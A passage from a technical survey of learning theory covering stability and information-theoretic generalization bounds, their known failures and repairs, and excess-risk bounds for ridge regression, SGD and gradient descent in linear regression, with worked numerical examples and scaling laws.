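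The training risk is lower. With n examples spread over 4n² directions, there is about an 88 per cent chance for large n that no two share a direction. Every prediction is then shifted towards its own training example, which lowers the average loss by about 1.5g, or 0.375γ. The term L/(32√n) comes from random variation in the lengths of the sampled vectors. A training set with at least √n/2 more short vectors than long ones has an average length at least a/(4√n) below 1.5a. Liu and Lu prove that the probability of drawing such a set is at least 3/32 for every n, and they halve this bound to allow for shared directions.

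In the numerical example, the population risk is 0.375 and a typical training risk is about 0.371, so the expected gap is roughly 0.0038. The general guarantee for the expected gap is 0.01, which is less than three times as large, so no theorem that assumes only γ-stability can improve on it by more than that factor. For single training sets, the upper and lower bounds match up to logarithmic factors at a fixed confidence level. The proof does not show how the gap must grow as the required confidence rises.

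This result limits what the theorem can guarantee, but it doesn't describe most stable algorithms. An algorithm that always predicts zero is also γ-stable, and its expected gap is zero. It has the same population risk of 0.375, so the other algorithm's gap comes entirely from fitting its training data better, without doing worse on new data. If g were as large as a, the other algorithm would usually fit every training example perfectly, and its population risk would still be 0.375.

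### Mutual information on easy problems

Xu and Raginsky's theorem requires control over how the loss varies between examples, whereas stochastic convex optimization limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) adapted the theorem to this setting in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. For an L-Lipschitz loss on a ball of radius R, they bound the expected gap by LR√(2I(S;W)/n). They also prove that for every n, some algorithm on some problem has a gap of at least LR/√(2n) while the bound is at most LR√(2/n), so the bound is at most twice the gap in these cases.

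The one-parameter loss zw shows how the bound and the gap can come so close. Here z is again 1 or −1 at random, and w is now limited to between −1 and 1. The ERM outputs 1 or −1, so its output contains at most one bit, or 0.69 nats, of information about the training set. At n = 10,000, the bound is 0.012 and the gap is 0.008.

Most algorithms output far more than one bit, and much of that information has no effect on the gap. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) compare several bounds on a simple case in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*. Each example is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the output is the sample mean, and the loss is squared error. The expected gap in this case is exactly 2p(1 − p)/n.

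Some of these bounds use conditional mutual information (CMI), which Steinke and Zakynthinou introduced in 2020. In their setup, there are n pairs of examples, and a coin flip chooses one example from each pair for training. CMI measures how much information the algorithm's output gives about the coin flips, given all 2n examples. It is at most n bits, so it is finite even when I(S;W) is infinite. A leave-one-out version uses n + 1 examples and measures how much information the output gives about which example the algorithm did not use. The table shows the values of the bounds for p = 0.4 and n = 10,000.

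| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected gap | 0.00005 |
| Bound from information about each example separately | 0.005 |
| Bound from information about the whole training set | 0.016 |
| Bound from CMI | 0.032 |
| Bound from leave-one-out CMI | 0.58 |

The leave-one-out bound does not shrink as n grows. Anyone who knows all 10,001 numbers and the mean of the 10,000 used can work out whether the number left out is 0 or 1, and the bound does not divide this information by n. Lu and colleagues improve the bound by leaving out m examples instead of one. As m grows, their bound approaches the ordinary mutual information bound.

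The bounds are loose partly because they omit the size of the losses. *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (2024) points out that the information in the difference between two losses cannot characterize the generalization gap on its own. An output may reveal which of two examples the algorithm trained on even when its losses on them are nearly equal. Several newer bounds therefore multiply the information by a measure of how much the losses differ.

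A small expected gap also gives limited assurance about the gap for any one training set. *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning* (2016) uses variational information J, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much the output depends on a random training example. For any rational t between 0 and 1, it constructs a case in which the gap has absolute value t with probability J/t. With J = 0.01, a gap of 0.5 can therefore occur in one in fifty training runs. An algorithm that usually ignores its data but occasionally memorizes them would behave this way.

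### Gradient descent that reveals its training set

With about n² short steps, gradient descent has a stability guarantee of order 1/√n. Haghifam and colleagues constructed a problem where gradient descent learns well with these settings but the information bounds fail completely.

They adapted a construction by Amir and colleagues. Each example is a list of d random zeros and ones, where d = 1.5n² × 2ⁿ. The loss is the sum of three terms: the squares of the parameters at positions where the example has a one, a very weak linear term at the same positions, and max{0, w(1), …, w(d)}, where w(i) is the parameter at position i. About 1.5n² positions are blank, meaning zero in all n training examples.

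The weak linear term pushes the parameters at the other positions slightly below zero. The blank parameters stay at zero, where they tie for the maximum, and each step lowers one of them by the step size η = 1/(n√(5n)). After 2n² steps, every blank parameter equals −η, and the rest are still very close to zero. A new example has a one at about half of the blank positions, which together add only about 0.15/n to its loss.

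But the output also shows which positions are blank. Every training example has a zero at all of these positions, while an unused example does with a probability of only about 2^(−1.5n²). Given any pair of examples, an observer can therefore almost certainly tell which one the algorithm used. The CMI is close to its maximum of n bits, so its bound stays at a constant as n grows. I(S;W) grows at least like n³, so its bound grows at least in proportion to n, while the true gap goes to zero. Haghifam and colleagues show that bounds based on single examples, or on the losses instead of the parameters, also fail.

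Theorists often try to get around such problems by adding Gaussian noise to the output. They bound the gap of the noisy model, then add the change in risk that the noise causes. For n = 100, the blank parameters are at −0.00045, so the noise in each parameter would have to be about that large to hide them. With about 2 × 10³⁴ parameters, the noise vector would be about 6 × 10¹³ long, while the parameters lie in a ball of radius 1. To keep its length to 0.1, the noise in each parameter would have to be below 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small to hide the blank parameters. Haghifam and colleagues prove that no amount of noise works, even if the analyst knows the distribution and chooses the best amount.

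PAC-Bayes bounds are also vacuous on this problem. They compare the distribution of a randomized algorithm's output with a reference distribution, and they hold with high probability over training sets. Both the classical version and a newer conditional one fail, with or without the noise. These results cover only one algorithm, on a problem with more than 2ⁿ parameters, and the noise is equally strong in every direction. One could still hope that a different learner would reveal less about its training data.

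### Information that every good learner reveals

Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, ruled this out for ordinary mutual information, using little more than mean estimation. Each example z has d coordinates equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and the loss is the squared distance between w and z. The mean of coordinate t is p(t)/√d, where p(t) lies between −1/3 and 1/3. The sample mean has excess risk at most 1/n for every such distribution and every d.

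Take any algorithm that guarantees an expected excess risk of ε with n examples, where ε is below 1/54. Up to logarithmic factors, on at least one of these distributions its output must carry information of order at least

d/(ε⁵n⁶).

The proof starts by drawing each p(t) at random from its range. The algorithm's excess risk is then the mean squared error of its estimates of the p(t), averaged over coordinates. Always guessing p(t) = 0 gives an error of 1/27 without using any data. The fingerprinting lemma, a result from the study of privacy attacks, shows that an algorithm can reduce this error only if its estimates correlate with the data. The squared error plus a weighted correlation is at least 1/27, so an error below 1/54 requires a weighted correlation above 1/54.

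Livni then proves that two correlated variables must share information. If the variables are suitably scaled and their expected product is β, their mutual information is at least β⁴/8 nats. The coordinates of an example are independent, so the information from different coordinates adds up, which gives the factor d.

For an algorithm with the optimal rate ε = 1/√n, the information is at least of order d/n^3.5. The resulting bound on the gap exceeds 1/√n once d is above about n^3.5, or 10¹⁴ parameters for n = 10,000. The constant in the proof, about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, raises this threshold much further. The theorem therefore establishes how information grows with d, but does not show how large the bound is for a real model.

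The information bound can become loose much sooner for particular algorithms. Suppose that the coordinates are normal with variance 1/d, and that the algorithm outputs the sample mean plus independent Gaussian noise with total variance s. Everything can then be calculated exactly. The table uses n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, and its last column gives the information bound up to a constant set by the scale of the loss.

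| Noise variance s | Expected gap | Expected excess risk | Information (nats) | √(2I/n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 347,000 | 8.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.0002 | 1.0 | 50 | 0.1 |

The noise is independent of the data, so it leaves the gap unchanged. It lowers the bound only by making the model much worse. In the last row, the excess risk is nine times the maximum for an algorithm that always outputs zero in Livni's problem.

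Livni also shows that the information bound can be no better than about √(d/n) for algorithms that get within order 1/n of the lowest training risk on this problem. Counting parameters gives the same bound for any algorithm, without using mutual information.

Livni left open whether CMI could do better. Its success with a similar problem in classification gave some hope. Ordinary mutual information is unbounded for any algorithm that learns thresholds on a line, but CMI gives optimal rates in the realizable case for classes of finite VC dimension, which include thresholds.

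*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi, 2025) recounts a 2024 result by Attias and colleagues for the linear loss −w·z on a ball of radius 1, with d at least of order n⁴ log n. In this setting, every algorithm that achieves the optimal rate has a CMI of order n on some distribution, so the bound does not shrink as n grows. They also describe an observer who can pick out a large share of the training examples from the fitted model with probability at least one third, and who rarely mistakes an unused example for a training example.

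### Repairing the conditional bounds

Sefidgaran and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring the information in a summary of the model. They project the fitted parameters onto a random line, add noise to the resulting number, and reconstruct a substitute model from this summary. The original model's expected gap is then at most a term based on the CMI of the summary, plus the difference between the expected gaps of the original and the substitute. The summary carries little information because it has one dimension instead of d.

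For the linear loss, this gives a bound of 8/√n for every algorithm, every distribution and every d. At n = 10,000 the bound is 0.08, whereas the earlier CMI bound stays constant as n grows. The result carries over to Livni's problem with a rate of 1/√n, because the squared lengths of w and z cancel in the expected gap, which therefore depends only on their inner product.

The substitute can have a similar gap without memorizing the data, so Sefidgaran and colleagues conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization. This is compatible with the theorem of Attias and colleagues because the theorem covers models that stay inside the ball, and the substitute can leave it. A substitute outside the ball is useful in a proof, but it does not show that a learner restricted to the ball could avoid memorization.

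A direct argument gives an even better bound for the linear loss. The gap is the inner product of w with the difference between the average training example and the true mean. Since w has length at most 1, the expected gap is at most 1/√n, or 0.01 at n = 10,000, for any algorithm, however much it memorizes. The repair removes a defect in the information bounds, but on this problem it does not yet improve on the direct argument.

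For the problem by Haghifam and colleagues, Sefidgaran and colleagues report that a version of mutual information that allows some loss of detail gives a bound of order 1/n, the same order as the true gap. Wang and Mao addressed the problem by combining information with a form of stability. For a wider family of problems, where the loss depends on the model through an inner product but need not be convex, the projected CMI bound shrinks like n^(−1/4).

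### Bounds that would be tight everywhere

Each repair so far responds to a particular counterexample. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) studied more generally whether a bound can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the population risk for every algorithm and distribution. Their first theorem covers bounds that depend only on the training set, the fitted model and the class of allowed models. If the VC dimension V is large and n is at most V/2, then for any such bound there is an algorithm and a distribution for which the bound is wrong by about (V − n)/(4V) or more in roughly half of the cases. At n = V/2, (V − n)/(4V) equals one eighth.

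The proof compares two situations that look the same to anyone who sees only the training set and the algorithm's output. Suppose that a class shatters 1,000 equally likely inputs, the correct labels are random, and n = 500. One algorithm happens to favour the correct labelling and outputs it, so its population risk is 0. Another outputs a random labelling that fits the training set. On average the training set misses about 606 of the inputs, and the second algorithm gets half of those wrong, so its risk is about 0.30. In both cases the training labels are random, and the output fits them but is otherwise random. Any risk estimate based only on the training set and the output must therefore be off by at least 0.15 in one of the two cases.

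Testing on held-out data would immediately distinguish the two situations, which the theorem allows because held-out examples are additional information. The theorem helps explain why Jiang and colleagues, in a 2020 empirical study of more than a dozen published bounds, found none that was uniformly tight.

Knowing the algorithm can help. For example, if it always outputs the same model, the training risk is an excellent estimate of the population risk. But Gastpar and colleagues also prove that an algorithm which learns some distributions well may be impossible to assess from its training data.

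A small example with arithmetic modulo 11 shows why. Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The algorithm assumes that a₂ = 0 whenever the data allow it, so given the single example (3, 5) with label 6, it outputs 2x₁. This output has no error if the true function is 2x₁, but it is wrong on 10 out of 11 inputs if the true function is 4x₁ + x₂, which also gives 6 for (3, 5). The training set, algorithm and output are the same in both cases, so no estimate based on them can be within 0.45 of the true error in both.

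The theorem extends this to any number of coefficients and any smaller number of examples. With 11 possible labels, every estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, so choosing between 0 and 0.91 by coin flip would do nearly as well as any estimate could.

In 2025 Gastpar and colleagues found that a tight bound exists if and only if the population risk has a small conditional variance given the training set, a result described in *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lₚ Correlation Vα* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026). For a deterministic algorithm and a known distribution this variance is always zero, so the condition matters only when several distributions are possible. In the modular example, if the two functions are equally likely, the conditional standard deviation is 0.45. The condition agrees with the fact that the best estimate of an unknown quantity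 under squared error is its conditional mean, and the conditional variance is the error that remains.

Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about which published bounds their theorems cover, and about whether it is reasonable to want uniform tightness. A bound can be good for image classifiers but poor for modular arithmetic. They say that anyone who proposes a bound for models with more parameters than the data can determine should state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for.

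### Exact formulas and noisy training

Exact formulas for the gap escape these limits because they depend on both the algorithm and the distribution. The best-known one is for the Gibbs algorithm, which picks a model at random with probability proportional to

π(w) × e^(−α × training risk of w).

Here π is a distribution chosen in advance, and α controls how strongly the algorithm prefers models that fit the data. As α goes to infinity, the algorithm becomes ERM. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Gibbs Algorithm with Symmetrized KL information*, proved that its expected gap is exactly

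(I(S;W) + L(S;W)) / α.

As in Xu and Raginsky's proof, I is the divergence of the real pair (S, W) from the decoupled pair. The second term, called lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), is the same divergence with the two pairs exchanged. The two divergences sum to the expected logarithm of the algorithm's output probability under the real pair minus its expectation under the decoupled pair. This logarithm is the sum of log π(w), a normalizing term that depends only on S, and −α times the training risk. The first two terms have the same average under both pairs, so they cancel, leaving α times the gap.

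For estimating the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, using a normal π that also has variance 1, the formula gives a gap of

2/(n(1 + 1/(2α))).

At n = 100, the gap approaches 0.02 for large α, which is the value for the sample mean. With α = 0.5 the gap is 0.01, but the output is so random that the excess risk is above 0.5. For losses between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues show that the gap is at most α/(2n), a simpler bound that doesn't require calculating the information exactly. With n = 10,000, this bound is 0.005 for α = 100 but 0.5 for α = 10,000, and it becomes vacuous as the algorithm approaches ERM.

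There is also an exact formula for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, which Haghifam and colleagues mention among the successes of the information approach. The leave-one-out setting shows how such an equality can arise. If one of n + 1 examples is left out, a classifier that fits the other n perfectly can be wrong only on that one. The list of errors reveals which example was left out if the classifier gets it wrong, and reveals nothing otherwise. The population risk therefore equals the information in the list divided by log(n + 1). With n = 999 and a risk of 0.05, the list carries 0.35 nats. But this formula only restates the risk, and measuring the information takes the same test examples as measuring the risk.

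In *The Method of Gaps*, Perlaza and Zou (2024) derive exact formulas for the generalization gap of any algorithm by comparing the algorithm with a Gibbs algorithm or with a worst-case distribution of the data. They describe the formulas as a way to understand the gap and connect it with other theories, not as an easier way to compute it.

Information bounds have been most useful in practice for noisy SGD. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics adds Gaussian noise to each step of SGD, and under some conditions its output comes close to that of a Gibbs algorithm after many steps. Haghifam and colleagues cite several groups that obtained non-vacuous bounds for this method with modern networks and datasets. Livni explains why this does not contradict the lower bound. In the worst case, the noise must grow with the dimension to keep the information small, and the algorithm then fits its training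 data badly. A real dataset may be easier, which we can check by measuring the training risk. If the noise has destroyed the fit, the training risk is high, and adding even a small bound on the generalization gap cannot produce a good guarantee.

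## Ridge regression and gradient methods on linear problems

The exact formula for the Gibbs algorithm contains information terms that are hard to compute. For linear regression, theorists have proved upper and lower bounds on the excess risk of several practical algorithms using only how much the inputs vary in each direction and how much of the signal lies in that direction. These bounds are specific to each problem instance, unlike the worst-case results for gradient descent.

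### Bias, variance and effective dimension

Linear regression predicts a number y from an input vector x of d numbers, using the inner product w·x. The labels follow y = w*·x + noise, where w* is the best model and the noise has mean zero and variance σ² for every input. The loss is the squared error. The dimension d may be larger than n, or infinite.

The covariance matrix of the inputs describes how they vary. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the inputs are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along the i-th direction (taking their mean to be zero). The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest. If wᵢ is the component of w along direction i, the excess risk of w is exactly

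Σ λᵢ(wᵢ − w*ᵢ)².

Errors in directions where the inputs barely vary therefore cost little.

Ridge regression minimizes the training risk plus a penalty ρ‖w‖². Suppose first that the training inputs have exactly the same covariance as the distribution. Ridge then estimates each component separately. It shrinks w*ᵢ by the factor λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ) and adds a random error from the label noise, so the expected excess risk from direction i is

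λᵢw*ᵢ² × (ρ/(λᵢ + ρ))² + (σ²/n) × (λᵢ/(λᵢ + ρ))².

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. If λᵢ is far above ρ, ridge learns the component well, and the variance is close to σ²/n, the same as for estimating a single mean. If λᵢ is far below ρ, ridge loses nearly all the signal in that direction but also picks up almost no noise.

Let k be the number of eigenvalues that are at least τ, where for now τ = ρ. The total variance is then about σ²D/n, where

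D = k + (1/τ²) Σ_{i>k} λᵢ²

is the effective dimension. Each direction above the threshold τ counts as 1, and each direction below it counts as (λᵢ/τ)². The total bias is about

B = τ² Σ_{i≤k} w*ᵢ²/λᵢ + Σ_{i>k} λᵢw*ᵢ².

Both approximations are at most four times too large.

Real training inputs do not have exactly the right covariance, and when d exceeds n they are far from it. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, showed that the same expressions still work with a larger threshold,

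τ = ρ + (1/n) Σ_{i>k} λᵢ.

The many weak directions together act like an extra penalty on the strong ones. Under some conditions on the inputs, the excess risk is at most a constant times B + σ²D/n and at least a smaller constant times the same expression. In the lower bound on the bias, the training inputs mix the directions, which creates cross terms that could cancel part of the error. To prevent this, the proof flips the sign of each component of w* at random, so the bound holds on average over sign patterns. A later version avoids the averaging by assuming that the inputs are symmetrically distributed.

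*Benign Overfitting of Constant-Stepsize SGD for Linear Regression* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proved matching bounds for one pass of SGD with a constant step size η. The algorithm starts at zero and outputs the average of its positions. On average, each step multiplies the error in direction i by 1 − ηλᵢ, so n steps remove most of the error only if λᵢ is well above the threshold, here τ = 1/(ηn). In those directions, the averaged output keeps about τ/λᵢ of the original error, which gives the same bias B as for ridge.

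For Gaussian inputs and n of at least 500, the expected excess risk of SGD is at least

B/50 + σ²D/(25n).

If η is below 1/(3Σλᵢ), the expected excess risk is also at most the sum of 4B, a constant times σ²D/n, and a term for the randomness of the inputs, which makes SGD's path noisy even when the labels are not. The lower bound relies on the noise having mean zero for every input. The expected excess risk then splits exactly into the error of SGD trained without label noise and the error of SGD started at w*, which cannot cancel because neither can be negative.

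### A worked example

Let the eigenvalues be λᵢ = 1/i², with infinitely many directions. They add up to about 1.645, so the upper bound applies only when the step size η is below about 0.2. Take η = 0.1, σ² = 1, and every component of w* equal to 1 or −1.

For n = 10,000 the threshold is 1/(0.1 × 10,000) = 0.001. The 31st eigenvalue is 0.00104 and the 32nd is 0.00098, so k = 31. The remaining directions together add 10.7, which gives D = 41.7 and a variance term of 0.0042. Although the model has infinitely many parameters, label noise adds about as much error as it would in an ordinary regression with 42 parameters.

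| n | Step size | k | D | Variance term, σ²D/n | Bias term, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 31 | 41.7 | 0.0042 | 0.042 |
| 40,000 | 0.1 | 63 | 83.8 | 0.0021 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 12.9 | 0.0013 | 0.13 |

With four times as much data, SGD learns twice as many directions, so the variance term only halves. The bias term also halves. The upper and lower bounds therefore both fall like 1/√n, and so does the excess risk. A smaller step size reduces the variance, but here it increases the bias by much more. Ridge with ρ = 0.001 has almost the same D and B as the first row.

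The bounds reliably predict the effect of more data but give only a rough idea of the error itself, because their constants are much less precise than their rate. At n = 10,000, the theorem's bounds on the excess risk are 0.001 and 0.21. Calculating each direction separately, and ignoring the small effect of random inputs, gives about 0.033.

### Fitting the training data perfectly

When d exceeds n, there are usually many models that fit every training label exactly, including the noise. Minimum-norm interpolation chooses the one with the shortest w. Ridge regression approaches this model as ρ goes to zero, and gradient descent started at zero approaches it as the number of steps grows.

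With no penalty, the threshold τ comes entirely from the weak directions. For λᵢ = 1/i², the eigenvalues after the k-th sum to about 1/k, so τ is about 1/(nk). The k-th eigenvalue, 1/k², falls to this level only when k is about n. The effective dimension is then of order n, so the variance is of order σ². *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) proved that in such cases the excess risk stays above a constant fraction of σ², however large n becomes. The excess risk of SGD on the same distribution falls at the rate 1/√n.

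Interpolation works only if the label noise can spread over many directions that hardly affect predictions. There must be far more than n of these weak directions, with eigenvalues of similar size whose sum is small compared with n. For eigenvalues of the form i^(−α)/ln^β(i + 1), Bartlett and colleagues showed that their conditions for success hold only if α = 1 and β > 1. The eigenvalues have an infinite sum at α = 1 and β = 1, and they fall too fast at any α above 1.

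The range is wider if the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. Bartlett and colleagues took eigenvalues that fall exponentially and added the same small amount to each. With n = 10,000, 100 million dimensions and added amounts that sum to 1, their upper bound is about 0.001, ignoring constants.

### Proving that one algorithm beats another

A proof that algorithm A beats algorithm B needs an upper bound for A and a lower bound for B. If the upper bounds are 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B, B's true excess risk could still be 0.001. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues note in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2026) that a 2017 comparison of ridge with another method used only the best upper bounds known at the time.

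A lower bound for interpolation and an upper bound for SGD allow a valid comparison of the two methods. When α = 1 and β = 2, interpolation succeeds, but its lower bound falls like 1/ln n, while the upper bound for SGD falls like 1/ln² n. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.11 and 0.012 at n = 10,000. SGD is therefore better once n is large enough for the difference in rates to outweigh the constants.

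*The Benefits of Implicit Regularization from SGD in Least Squares Problems* (Zou, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares SGD with ridge regression, first on problems whose inputs have a single nonzero coordinate. On every such problem, when both methods have the same number of examples, the error of SGD with a well-chosen step size is at most a constant factor larger than that of ridge with the best penalty. On some of these problems, ridge needs almost n² examples to match SGD with n. For example, if SGD has 10,000 examples, ridge can have about a million and its error will still be lower by at most a constant factor.

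For Gaussian inputs, SGD may need more examples than ridge. In Zou and colleagues' theorem, the increase depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic factor, and the flatness of the spectrum, measured by Σλᵢ/(nλₙ). With 2n equal eigenvalues, this last quantity is 2, and SGD nearly matches ridge. With λᵢ = 1/i² and n = 10,000, it is about 16,000, which is too large for the theorem to be of practical use.

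*Stochastic gradient descent with initial regularization* (Kahalé, 2026) avoids the condition on the spectrum by adding a penalty to SGD during the first part of the run. For any ridge penalty of order 1/n or larger, this version's excess risk is at most about log² n times that of ridge. That factor is about 85 at n = 10,000, so the guarantee concerns rates and allows a large difference in actual error.

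Full-batch gradient descent does better still. Wu and colleagues proved that if the signal-to-noise ratio is bounded, gradient descent with a suitable number of steps is at most a constant factor worse than ridge on every linear problem that meets their assumptions. An earlier result gave a factor of 1.69 but required w* to be equally likely to point in any direction. The new proof matches ridge with penalty ρ to gradient descent with ηT = 1/ρ, where T is the number of steps, and compares an upper bound for gradient descent with the lower bound for ridge.

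Gradient descent can also be much better than ridge, because it removes errors in strong directions exponentially fast. In a direction with λᵢ = 0.01, ridge with ρ = 0.001 leaves 9 per cent of the component unlearned. If the training covariance is accurate, gradient descent with ηT = 1,000 leaves e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. Reducing this bias in ridge requires a lower ρ, which increases the noise from the weak directions.

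This limits how fast ridge regression can learn, even on an easy problem. With λᵢ = 1/i², the bias in the first direction alone is of order ρ², and the variance is of order 1/(n√ρ). Their sum is smallest when ρ is about n^(−0.4), which gives an excess risk of order n^(−0.8). Gradient descent has no such limit and can approach the rate 1/n.

The table compares the three algorithms when λᵢ = 1/i² and the signal λᵢw*ᵢ² falls roughly like i^(−b). A larger b makes the problem easier because more of the signal lies in strong directions. The entries are the worst-case rates that Wu and colleagues derive for such problems, without constants and logarithms, and the brackets give their values at n = 10,000.

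| b | Ridge | One pass of SGD | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | n^(−0.29) (0.07) | n^(−0.20) (0.16) | n^(−0.29) (0.07) |
| 3 | n^(−0.67) (0.002) | n^(−0.67) (0.002) | n^(−0.67) (0.002) |
| 9 | n^(−0.80) (0.0006) | n^(−0.89) (0.0003) | n^(−0.89) (0.0003) |

SGD is worse than ridge on the hard problems, because one pass is too short to learn the weak directions, but better on the easy ones. Gradient descent has the best possible rate in every row, matching a lower bound that holds for all algorithms.

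However, gradient descent does not dominate SGD on every linear problem. Wu and colleagues constructed an example that has one strong direction with eigenvalue n^(−0.9) and at least n² very weak directions whose eigenvalues add up to about 1. The weak directions act as a penalty of about 1/n that gradient descent cannot remove, no matter how long it runs. The excess risk of gradient descent is at least of order n^(−0.2), while that of SGD is at most of order log(n)/n.

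SGD has this advantage only at enormous training-set sizes. At n = 10,000, gradient descent run to convergence leaves about 28 per cent of the signal component unlearned, while SGD with the theorem's step sizes leaves almost 90 per cent. By the same calculation, SGD overtakes gradient descent only when n is around 10³⁰. The example rules out a general theorem, but it gives no reason to prefer SGD on real data. Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent is never more than a constant factor worse than SGD on spectra that fall quickly and without sudden drops, including all power laws.

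With well-chosen settings, SGD that makes several full passes over the data is never worse than gradient descent or one-pass SGD. It is identical to one-pass SGD if it stops after the first pass, and it approaches gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Whether it can do much better than both is an open question. SGD that instead draws examples with replacement is no better than gradient descent on linear problems.

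### Scaling laws for linear models

A scaling law is a formula for how error falls as the model and the training set grow. Researchers usually fit such laws to measurements, but for linear models they can prove them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, studied a model with M parameters that sees only M random combinations of the coordinates of an infinite-dimensional input. They trained it with one pass of SGD, using a step size that shrinks over the run. If λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, and the components of w* are random with equal variance, the expected excess risk over the best infinite-dimensional model is of order

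M^(−(a−1)) + n^(−(a−1)/a),

up to logarithms. This holds for every M and n.

The exponents come from counting directions. A linear model with M parameters can represent at most M independent directions, so it misses at least the signal in the rest of the spectrum, which is about 1/M for a = 2. SGD learns about √(ηn) directions from n examples, and missing the others contributes about 1/√(ηn), the larger part of the bias in the worked example.

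Lin and colleagues proved that the missed signal puts a lower bound on both terms, so these exponents are exact. In simulations with a = 2, they fitted exponents of 1.07 for M and 0.49 for n, compared with theoretical values of 1 and 0.5.

The formula also shows why a larger model need not overfit here. In classical theory, variance grows with the number of parameters. In this problem it is of order

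min{M, (ηn)^(1/a)}/n,

so it stops growing once the model has more parameters than SGD has time to use. For n = 10,000, η = 0.1 and a = 2, it levels off at about 0.003, one tenth of the error from unlearned directions. If computing cost is proportional to M × n, the best plan for a = 2 is to increase n in proportion to M².

Better step-size schedules cannot improve the exponents indefinitely. In a continuous-time model of SGD, *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) gives matching lower bounds for all admissible schedules. But reusing data can help. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (Lin, Wu and Bartlett, 2025) proves that when b is below a, repeated examples help about as much as fresh ones until the number of steps reaches order n^(a/b). For a = 2, b = 1.4 and n = 10,000, this limit is about 50 passes over the data, ignoring constants. Reuse then lowers the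 excess risk from order n^(−0.20) to n^(−0.29) if the model is large enough.

The lower bound comes from comparing SGD with gradient descent. When SGD draws its examples at random from the training set, its parameters, averaged over all possible draws, exactly equal those of gradient descent. Random variation around that average can only increase the expected squared error, so gradient descent's excess risk is a lower bound for SGD's. For another family of problems, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that the number of useful passes grows like a power of log n.

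### What the assumptions cost

The proofs for ridge, SGD and gradient descent all start from explicit formulas for the fitted model. Wu and colleagues note that such formulas are generally unavailable outside linear regression. They leave open how early-stopped gradient descent compares with using a penalty, even in logistic regression, the standard linear method for classification.

The lower bounds also need well-specified noise, meaning noise with mean zero for every input. If the true relationship is curved, a linear model makes systematic errors that depend on x, and the exact split into bias and variance no longer holds. The upper bounds for SGD hold under a weaker assumption, so in that case there may be an upper bound without a matching lower bound. Even in the linear case, the upper and lower bounds by Lin and colleagues no longer match when b is at least a + 1.

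Forecasting with the bounds also requires knowing the spectrum. With 10,000 examples, the training inputs have at most 10,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so if the inputs have more dimensions than that, one has to extrapolate the rest. The extrapolation has little effect on SGD in the worked example, where the first hundred directions account for nearly all of D, but a large effect on interpolation, which depends on the weakest directions. The bias is harder to forecast because it depends on w*, the vector to be learned.

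### Cramér–Rao bounds for networks

Cramér–Rao bounds can give lower bounds for nonlinear models without a formula for the algorithm's output. They use the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the distribution of the data changes with a parameter. An unbiased estimator, one that is right on average for every parameter value, has a variance of at least one divided by the Fisher information. For the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ², the information in n examples is n/σ², so the lower bound is σ²/n, which the sample mean achieves.

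A Bayesian version of the Cramér–Rao bound also covers biased estimators, if the parameters come from a known distribution. *Lower Bounds on the Generalization Error of Nonlinear Learning Models* (Seroussi and Zeitouni, 2021) applies it to labels generated by a network with two layers of random Gaussian weights, plus noise. The inputs are also Gaussian, and the input dimension, the number of hidden units and n all grow in proportion. The result is a lower bound on the excess risk of every algorithm, including those that do not output a network. It averages over random target networks, so it does not give the learning curve for any particular one.

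The bound is exact for a network with a linear activation function. Without label noise, it equals a fraction 1 − n/d of the signal's variance when the input dimension d exceeds the number of examples n, because n examples determine the signal along only n of the d directions. With twice as many dimensions as examples, the bound is half of the variance. With a nonlinear activation, the bound still holds, but Seroussi and Zeitouni do not prove that any algorithm achieves it. The bound also goes to zero when the noise vanishes and n exceeds d, even if the network has far more weights than there are examples, so in that case it does not show how many examples a nonlinear network needs.

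Seroussi and Zeitouni also derived a bound for unbiased estimators, which is σ² times the expected rank of the Fisher information matrix, divided by n. In linear regression with d below n, this is the familiar σ²d/n. A network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden units has about 10,000 weights, so if the matrix had full rank, the bound at n = 1,000 would be ten times the noise variance. They show that the rank is large for standard nonlinear networks, and conclude that any algorithm that learns them well in high dimension must be biased. Ridge and early-stopped gradient descent are biased because they fit the weak directions only partly, to limit the effect of noise.

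## A fixed algorithm with the best possible training data

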